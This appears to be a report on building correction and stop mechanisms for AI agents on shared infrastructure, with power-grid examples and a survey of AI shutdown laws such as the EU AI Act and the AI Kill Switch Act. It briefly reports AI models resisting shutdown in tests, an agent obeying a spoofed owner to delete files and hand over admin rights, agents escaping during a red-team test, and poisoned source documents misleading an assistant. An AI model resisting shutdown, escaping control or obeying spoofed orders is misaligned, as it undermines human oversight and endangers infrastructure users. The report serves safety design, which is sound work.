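Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to real control rooms. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people cope worse when it failed. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find this trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the nuclear study had not properly tested it. The nuclear study is closer to a grid dispatcher's work. One study is not enough to outweigh 18 others, but it gives reason to doubt that results from students or simplified tasks predict how often a trained crew will fail.

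## How should a correction mechanism for AI agents on shared infrastructure be built?

People who override an automated controller often have to act before they can find out who depends on it. With an AI agent, designers can gather much of that information in advance, because they decide which systems the agent can reach, how it divides up a task and which programs carry out its commands. The accidents and outages suggest seven requirements for a correction mechanism. Most are ordinary practice in at least one industry, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work for AI agents.

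### What to settle before the agent starts

At Lac-Mégantic, firefighters shut down an engine without knowing that the train's brakes depended on it. A register of what each agent supports would give people that information before they press stop. It would list:

- the jobs the agent has in progress and any data it has locked
- the jobs it has scheduled and any other agents it has started
- the services that use its output, with a phone number for each

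Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly recommends tracking every process an agent has started or delegated to other agents.

Staff would struggle to keep such a list up to date by hand. Software could build most of it from access records, for example by adding any program that has read the agent's output in the past month. The owners of rarely used services, such as a backup system that runs only in emergencies, would still have to add those services themselves.

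The register should cover information as well as equipment. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action to a grid operator because someone has tampered with its source documents. The switching puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools then reuse the same false information.

The crew over Überlingen had seconds to choose between two contradictory orders. An AI agent could receive conflicting orders from its user, the company that deployed it, the cloud provider and the owner of the infrastructure, so these parties need to agree beforehand whose order prevails. One workable ranking puts automatic protection first, then the infrastructure operator's emergency orders, then the deployer and finally the user. Any of these could pause the agent, but none could restart it against an order from one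 ranked higher. On a power grid, neighbouring companies could also veto switching that would overload their lines.

Carlucci and colleagues combined the published safety frameworks of several AI companies. The frameworks name someone who may expand an agent's deployment, but nobody with the authority to reduce it, or to pause, restrict or reroute the company's internal agents. The companies may have assigned that authority privately.

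The mechanism also has to verify who is giving the order. Perez describes a stranger who only had to change their display name to match the owner's before an agent obeyed their orders to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights.

Designers also need to define a safe state for each stage of a task by deciding whether the agent should hold, finish or go back when it is told to stop. Standing still was a poor safe state for Waymo's cars when they blocked intersections. Perez compares the problem to a chemical plant, where the running process controls heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

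Changing the order of an agent's work can often make it easier to stop the agent safely. For example, an agent replacing 400 staff accounts could handle one person at a time, creating each new account before deleting the old one. A stop would then leave at most one person with two accounts.

### Simulating the correction

The dispatchers at Landesbergen joined the busbars without calculating the flows or considering the relay setting at the other end of the line. A correction mechanism could make both checks automatically. It would calculate the effect of each step of the proposed correction from the system's current state and compare the result with every relevant limit, including the neighbours'. If a step would break a limit, the screen would show which limit and whom to call. For a computer service, the mechanism would estimate how many requests the correction would send to each shared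 service and compare that with the shared service's capacity.

Neighbouring companies may not want to share all their data. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of research on switching, notes that interconnected grids may need decentralised methods, in which no single centre solves the whole problem. A company could then report whether a proposed flow would overload its lines, without sharing its full grid model.

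Planners at two European grid companies are evaluating software that could do part of this work. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes the program, which comes from the grid company Elia Group and suggests switching actions to relieve overloaded lines.

The program first uses a simplified calculation to test tens of thousands of grid configurations a second. Before planners see the promising ones, it recalculates them in full, simulating the failure of one piece of equipment at a time. It starts with the 20 failures that looked worst in the simplified calculation, so it can quickly discard a configuration that would make overloads worse.

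The whole process takes less than 15 minutes. Planners doing this work by hand take about 45 minutes in Germany and aim for less than 30 in Belgium. The program spends seven minutes importing the grid data, but a correction mechanism could keep that data loaded. Checking one proposed correction should also be much quicker than searching for the best of many.

*Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tested another program on 71 past days of data from the German grid. The program reduced simulated redispatch, the paid changes to power stations' output, by about 7 per cent. Operators said that some of its proposals might not be worth the effort of coordinating with power station staff. The grid company TenneT has developed a similar tool, GridOptions, according to *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential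 Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026). These tools support planning, usually a day ahead. They show that such calculations are feasible on real grids, but not that they would be fast enough in an emergency.

A simulation can also be wrong, as one based on Spain's official rules could have been in 2025. Westerbeck and colleagues' program leaves out short-circuit currents and dynamic stability, so operators have to study those separately. After each step, the mechanism should compare measurements with the prediction and reverse the step if the two differ too much. *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022) proposes a related method, in which a controller uses feedback after a failure to work out a remedy instead of following a fixed plan. Feedback can't replace the simulation, though, because a failure can come too soon for the step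 to be reversed. At Landesbergen, for example, the line tripped two seconds after the switching.

### Throttle, pause, isolate or terminate

In May 2026, an international meeting in Singapore led to a consensus on AI safety research, along with ten principles for managing AI agents. One principle is interruptibility, which means that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should provide interventions of different strengths, and the companies that deploy agents should decide when to use each one. The table's last column relates the earlier cases to these interventions.

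| Intervention | Effect on the agent | What can go wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | It can take fewer actions per minute | Harmful actions continue more slowly, and others wait longer for its work |
| Pause | It starts nothing new but keeps its place in the task | Data stays locked, and half-finished changes remain |
| Isolate | It loses access to certain systems or other agents | Services that need its output no longer receive it |
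| Terminate | Its program ends and its passwords stop working | Someone else has to finish or undo the task |

A gentler intervention can do more harm than a stronger one. For example, if throttling makes an agent wait ten minutes between two switching actions, any overload caused by the first lasts ten minutes longer.

The controls have to work whatever the agent does. Perez explains that a model's output becomes an action only when another program carries it out, so operators can stop the agent there by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. Telling the model to accept shutdown is much less reliable. Perez cites tests of thirteen models by Schlatter and colleagues, first published in 2025, in which most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which ranks above the user's instructions. Newer models may behave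 differently.

When operators isolate or terminate an agent that runs equipment, a person or another system has to take over. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would then need.

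### Reversing what the agent has done

Under the Singapore principles, whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs must be prepared not only to halt the agent but also to reverse its effects when necessary. This may be the company that deployed the agent, the platform provider or both. If a faulty agent has opened 50 customers' firewalls, terminating it leaves the firewalls open. The customers may not know they are open, so someone with access has to close them.

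*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a rollback could work. The system returns the agent to a saved checkpoint and, for each change the agent has made to other systems since then, carries out an inverse action if one exists. These inverse actions have to run in the right order. For example, if an agent has moved all traffic from one server to another and then switched off the first server, the system has to switch that server back on before returning the traffic.

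Rollback is the most demanding of the architecture's six kinds of interruption, because developers must provide the checkpoints and inverse actions in advance. The architecture also allows a postponed decision to become a rollback if time runs out, which is sensible only at stages where rolling back is safe. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that a rollback can also leave an agent's state inconsistent with the outside world, and that some of its effects may not be recorded.

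There is little evidence from live cloud services on safeguards such as rollback. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, found that the evidence comes mainly from software repositories and testbeds. One system it covers, STRATUS, uses agents to repair cloud services and undoes repairs that would leave the service worse.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) reports a small pilot study of agents that configured computer networks. When the researchers introduced faults, the agents abandoned the task and did not damage neighbouring customers' connections. The network also kept each customer's traffic separate, which limited the possible damage regardless of which interface the agents used. Four runs under faults are too few to show how often agents fail safely, but the study gives some support for building limits into the infrastructure instead of relying on the agent's caution.

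### Halting an agent on the four-node grid

The four-node grid carries 600 MW from a power station at A to a city at D, half through B and half through C. Suppose hot weather will soon reduce the limit on line B-D from 310 to 250 MW, and its owner uses an AI agent to prepare. The agent plans two steps:

1. Close the link between B and C.
2. Move 40 MW of generation from A to a power station in the city, so that only 560 MW has to cross the grid.

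After both steps, B-D carries 224 MW and C-D carries 336 MW, both within their limits. But after the first step alone, C-D carries 360 MW, 10 MW above its limit. Suppose its relay allows this overload for ten minutes, and an engineer worried by the unexpected switching halts the agent between the steps.

| Choice | B-D (MW) | C-D (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt and do nothing more | 240, then 600 | 360, then 0 | C-D trips after ten minutes, then B-D trips and the city loses its supply |
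| Complete the second step within five minutes | 224 | 336 | The grid is ready for the hot weather |
| Complete the second step in 15 minutes | 240, then 600 | 360, then 0 | C-D trips before the change takes effect |
| Reverse the first step | 300 | 300 | Both lines are within today's limits, but B-D still needs relief |

Halting causes a blackout, even though it looks cautious. Completing the second step works only if the city's power station responds before C-D's relay trips the line. In 2006, German dispatchers needed at least 15 minutes to arrange such a change. Reopening the link takes perhaps a minute, so reversing is the best choice unless the engineer knows the power station can respond quickly. If the agent's commands looked wrong, a person or an ordinary control program should carry out the reversal.

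The engineer can't wait indefinitely, because reopening the link doesn't help once C-D has tripped. So the mechanism must check the state of the grid before it carries out a prepared reversal.

Designers could have avoided the problem by swapping the steps. Moving the generation first would reduce the flow on each route to 280 MW, and closing the link would then bring C-D to 336 MW. No line would exceed its current limit at any stage, so the engineer could halt the agent between the steps without causing an overload. The grid would still violate the N-1 rule, because losing C-D would put 560 MW on B-D.

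### When to check first

A check is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of waiting for it:

d × p × H > r × t

- d is the share of harmful overrides that the check catches.
- p is the chance that an unchecked override causes harm elsewhere.
- H is the size of that harm.
- r is the harm from each minute of delay.
- t is the time the check takes, in minutes.

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.8, p is 0.05, H is £2 million and the check takes three minutes. The check then prevents £80,000 of harm on average. If each minute of delay costs £10,000, waiting costs £30,000, so the operator should check first. If each minute costs £50,000, waiting costs £150,000, so the operator should act at once.

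The value of p is usually unknown, but operators can calculate how large it must be for the check to be worthwhile. In this example, p must be above about 1.9 per cent at £10,000 a minute, and above about 9.4 per cent at £50,000 a minute. Experienced staff may be able to judge whether p is above or below such a threshold.

If pausing the agent is safe at that stage and reduces the cost of delay from £50,000 to £10,000 a minute, the operator can pause it first and then check.

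The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily, but on the four-node grid the first ten minutes of waiting do almost no harm and the eleventh could cut off the city's supply. With a deadline like that, operators need to know whether the check will finish in time. The rule also leaves out false alarms, when a check blocks a correction that would have helped. H has to include harm to everyone affected, because a company that counts only its own losses will check too rarely.

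Carlucci and colleagues warn that an otherwise correct intervention can fail if it is delayed. Operators can reduce this risk by doing most of the checking in advance. European grid rules permit temporary overloads after a failure if operators have already defined a remedy, according to *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization*. Some operators choose the remedy from a library of precalculated cases.

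*Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) suggests that a small library of grid configurations may be enough. In its simulations, choosing among four selected configurations took less than two hours of computing, while finding a new one for every time step took more than two days and reduced generation costs only slightly further. Engineers would still have to check the four configurations for stability and compliance with the N-1 rule. Designers could similarly prepare and check a stop for each stage of an AI agent's task. At £50,000 a minute, taking six seconds to confirm that the prepared stop still applies would cost only £5,000.

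### Ending an override

Senior managers at the London Metal Exchange did not know that staff had switched off the price bands, and the exchange had no reliable log of the settings. When someone overrides an AI agent, everyone the register lists as depending on that agent should therefore see the override on their screens. A log should record who made the override, when and why, along with the previous settings.

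Overrides should also expire. For example, an override could last 30 minutes unless somebody renews it, with a warning five minutes before the end. The person renewing it would then have to consider whether it is still needed.

Automatic expiry has risks too, as Amazon's leases showed. A price band that came back during a surge could suddenly block many genuine orders. Where a sudden return could do harm, the system should restore the limit gradually or alert a named manager at expiry. CISA advises operators to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be switched off or on, and to keep control of this themselves.

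Restarting needs the same care, as Google learned when copies of a program restarted together and overloaded a database. If 1,000 agents had been stopped, operators could restart 10, then 30, 90, 270 and finally the remaining 600. At five-minute intervals, the last group would start 20 minutes after the first. If the second group caused trouble, only 40 agents would be running.

*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends pairing every stop mechanism with a safe way to resume in case the stop proves unnecessary. Each agent should check the current state of its task before it resumes, because someone may have finished or undone the work in the meantime.

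### Testing the stop

Cloudflare's engineers had used their kill switch before, but never on the kind of rule that caused the outage in December 2025. Tests of stopping an agent therefore need to cover every kind of task and every stage of each task. Suppose stopping an agent causes trouble in only one of 20 equally long stages. Staff who stopped it at random moments would need about 45 tests for a 90 per cent chance of finding the fault, while stopping it once in each stage would be certain to reach the faulty stage within 20 tests.

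Staff should test the mechanism on a copy of the system first, then stop a single live agent at a quiet time, with people ready to restore its work. They should measure the effect on neighbouring services as well as how quickly the agent stops. Thapa and colleagues include the time from detecting a problem to containing it among five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. The other organisations in the register should take part too, since a test inside one company can't show whether the others will respond when called.

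The additional software can itself fail or come under attack. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. According to Perez, they discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A register of dependencies could also help attackers choose their targets.

The basic stop should therefore be simple and independent of the other tools. If the register or simulation is unavailable, people should still be able to stop the agent, but they should see a warning that nobody has checked the effects.

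### A stop that people will use

People don't always use a stop control, even a simple one. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind passengers about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another passenger that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign cost little and may have helped, but two incidents are too few to be sure.

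Training does not solve the problem either. Perez cites research showing that pilots abandon an unstable landing approach and climb away only about 3 per cent of the time, although they are required to.

If people had to search a register, run a simulation and get approval before stopping an AI agent, they would probably stop it even less often. Designers can avoid this by separating the pause from the decisions that follow. Anyone could press a pause button that puts the agent into the safe state prepared for its current stage. The register search and simulation would then run while the agent waits, and the person in charge would decide whether to resume, reverse or terminate the task. The pause would sometimes do harm, because a safe state prepared in advance can be wrong for the conditions at the time.

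Making AI agents easy to pause would also lead to some unnecessary stops. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a passenger's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. With AI agents, recording who pressed the pause button would discourage misuse without making the button harder to find.

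## What do laws and standards require of a stop?

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. Chemical plants and railways need more elaborate rules, because an abrupt stop can itself cause harm and the person who sees the danger often doesn't control the machine. Perez uses these three cases and a fourth, agentic AI, to judge how well the new laws on AI deal with stopping.

### Four types of stop

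| Type | Who can stop it | What justifies a stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | A danger that people nearby can see | People don't press the button, or press it without cause |
| Process plant | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Readings beyond limits set in advance | An abrupt stop can release heat, pressure or toxic material |
| Railway | Passengers raise the alarm, and staff decide where to stop | Events listed in rulebooks | Stopping one train affects the trains around it |
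| Agentic AI | Several companies, each controlling one part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Other parts keep running, and the agent may work around the stop |

Laws on industrial plants cover how to stop as well as whether to stop. When a US court halts a dangerous workplace operation, the staff needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner" may stay. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. One reason to separate these powers is that the person who notices a leak may not know which valve to close first.

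Railways made protecting other trains part of the procedure for stopping. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rulebook in London, if a train stopped on the line, its guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip detonators to the rail. These small charges exploded under the wheels of the next train to warn its driver. The driver had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

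For an AI agent, Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene:

- the model that produces the instructions
- the connections to tools and other services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors
- the power supply

Different companies usually control these, and a stop at one may not last. If the deployer shuts down the program's server, for example, someone may restart the program elsewhere.

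The four types can overlap. Stopping an agent that switches power lines would require a careful sequence, as in a plant shutdown, and warnings to neighbours, as in a railway stop. It would also require controls that the agent can't bypass.

### Seven binding requirements in forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards, international agreements and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop, to be able to stop, or to obey an official order to stop. None fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

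The seven come from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. This requirement has little to do with safety, and the system keeps running for everyone else. Vietnam's law comes closest to a full division of duties. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a government agency can also require suspension. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but no rule specifies which agency should act.

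The law is somewhat stronger than the count makes it look. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, which mainly concern users in distress, and several others are voluntary. Perez also left out laws on existing activities, such as vehicle codes, so emergency rules for grids and railways do not appear. The lack of rules on coordination and restarting is a more serious finding, because even the laws that require a stop have none.

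### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

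Article 26(5) covers the deployer, the organisation using the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the provider's instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

Neither duty applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

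The Act does not define a safe state. In the four-node example, halting the agent between its two steps left a neighbour's line overloaded. A provider could argue that the agent had still halted safely, since the article refers to the AI system and not to whatever it controls. Reading the article to include the grid would fit the purpose of preventing harm much better, but a provider can't design for every grid its customers run, so it would have to define the safe state together with the deployer.

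Perez points out other gaps. The Act doesn't specify who within an organisation may order a stop, what evidence they need, or who is accountable if the stop comes too late. Public authorities can't use the built-in stop. They can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, which may include disabling it, but the company can have up to 15 working days to comply. The Act sets out whom companies must inform, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Article 26(5) doesn't require deployers to warn neighbouring operators, who may have only seconds or minutes to react.

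### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered a model in training, the finished model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

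The infrastructure clause directly addressed harm elsewhere, but developers would have struggled to apply it. A developer may know which companies pay for its model without knowing that one of them uses it to schedule repairs at a waterworks. The clause would have worked better alongside a register of what each agent supports.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a similar bill in Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to take four measures:

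1. Stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output.
2. Terminate users' access.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill covers a company's AI system only if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A grid company that uses an agent only on its own network would therefore fall outside the bill, though the company supplying the model might be covered.

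The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four measures after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and loss of control, none of which requires deaths or damage. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

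Several provisions would help people who depend on the system:

- The order must be proportionate to the incident.
- The company must preserve the model and its operating records, which investigators would need.
- It must tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them.
- When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down or moving dependent operations to a backup or earlier version.
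- The Secretary must also consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The last two provisions apply to writing the rules. For an emergency order, the Secretary has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the departments that oversee energy or transport. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The bill gives no similar right to a hospital or grid operator that relies on the system. It also sets no conditions for switching the system back on.

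Supporters and reporters differ on whether the bill would have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to that incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, while the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as happening in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. The model's unreleased status would still be a problem, because the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

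At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill by Republican senator John Kennedy in September.

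### Guidance for industrial control

The laws and bills above deal mainly with companies that build or sell AI, while the December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies in seven countries is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), one of the partners, describes four principles, the first of which is to understand the particular risks that AI brings to industrial control.

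The guidance calls for the fallback to conventional automation or manual control described earlier, and for clear procedures that keep people involved in the AI's decisions. It is advice, so an operator can ignore it without penalty. But operators are better placed than a model's developer to know what a pump or switch supplies, and the fallback has to exist at their site.

Human involvement is only a partial safeguard, because people can be fully in control and still lack vital information, as the dispatchers at Landesbergen did.

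### Who should be able to order a stop?

Supporters of a government power to order shutdowns argue that no US law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems, or gives the government a clear way to make them. The government had to use export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5. Anthropic objected to that order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a law set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

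Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is misdirected. Giella quotes him saying that AI systems are not yet able to "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down. He would rather make monitoring mandatory. Monitoring would help, since nobody can stop an agent they haven't noticed. But his argument about whether a stop would work doesn't settle who had the right to order one, which was the issue in the Fable 5 dispute.

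Perez wants every company that controls one of the six places to maintain a way to stop the agent there. The companies would have to agree on a plan before deployment, and a public agency could order them to act together in an emergency. Each order would name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short time unless renewed. The response to the Conficker computer worm, which spread from 2008, shows why Perez doesn't rely on goodwill. Security companies and internet registries worked together to contain the worm, but one participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would quit.

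The Singapore consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) also concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable. For shared infrastructure, this favours letting the operator decide first whether to stop an agent. A grid company can cut one agent off from its switches in seconds, whereas a government order to shut down the model would also stop agents that were working well elsewhere. The government's power is more useful when the fault is in the model or when a company refuses to act.

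### How much evidence is enough?

Regulators sometimes have to order a stop before they know the cause of an accident. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. No investigation had yet established the cause. US regulators let each aircraft fly again only after its operator had made the required corrections.

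A broad stop is harder to justify when the systems differ. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order, partly because it assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government replaced it with a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the suspension may not have been the only reason.

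Copies of an AI model can share a fault, as the aircraft did, but companies connect them to different equipment with different safeguards, as with the rigs. Evidence of a fault in the model can therefore justify stopping every copy, while evidence that one company gave its agent too much access justifies stopping only that agent.

Most of this evidence would come from the companies themselves. Under the EU AI Act, the deployer decides whether a risk exists, but it relies on instructions written by the provider. California and New York require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither state's law gives whoever receives the report the power to stop the model.

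People outside these companies have even less influence. An EU resident can complain to the national authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account, so complaining is of little use to a neighbouring operator who sees a line overheating.

### Who pays for a harmful stop?

Perez found that AI laws that require a way to stop a system don't settle who is liable for a wrongful stop. The Kill Switch Act has no provision to compensate third parties. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses that use frontier models.

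Suppose the government shuts down a model because a trading firm's agent has gone out of control. A medicine distributor uses the same model to plan deliveries and spends £2 million on doing the work by hand. Each possible payer would have a different incentive:

- If the distributor pays, it has a reason to keep a backup, but it bears the cost of a fault it didn't cause.
- If the developer pays, it has a reason to build narrower stops, but also to hide incidents that might lead to an order.
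- If the government pays, officials have a reason to limit their orders, but they may also hesitate in an emergency.

London's transport byelaws fine anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a passenger who stops something by mistake, but with a sensible reason to worry, has little to fear. Misuse still delays other passengers, and fining the culprit does not compensate them. The train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes per alarm.

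The same separation could work for AI. A person or agency that ordered a reasonable stop would not be liable. A public fund would compensate third parties, then recover the money from any developer or deployer whose negligence had made the stop necessary. Claims would be hard to assess because the fund would have to estimate what the distributor would have lost if the model had kept running.
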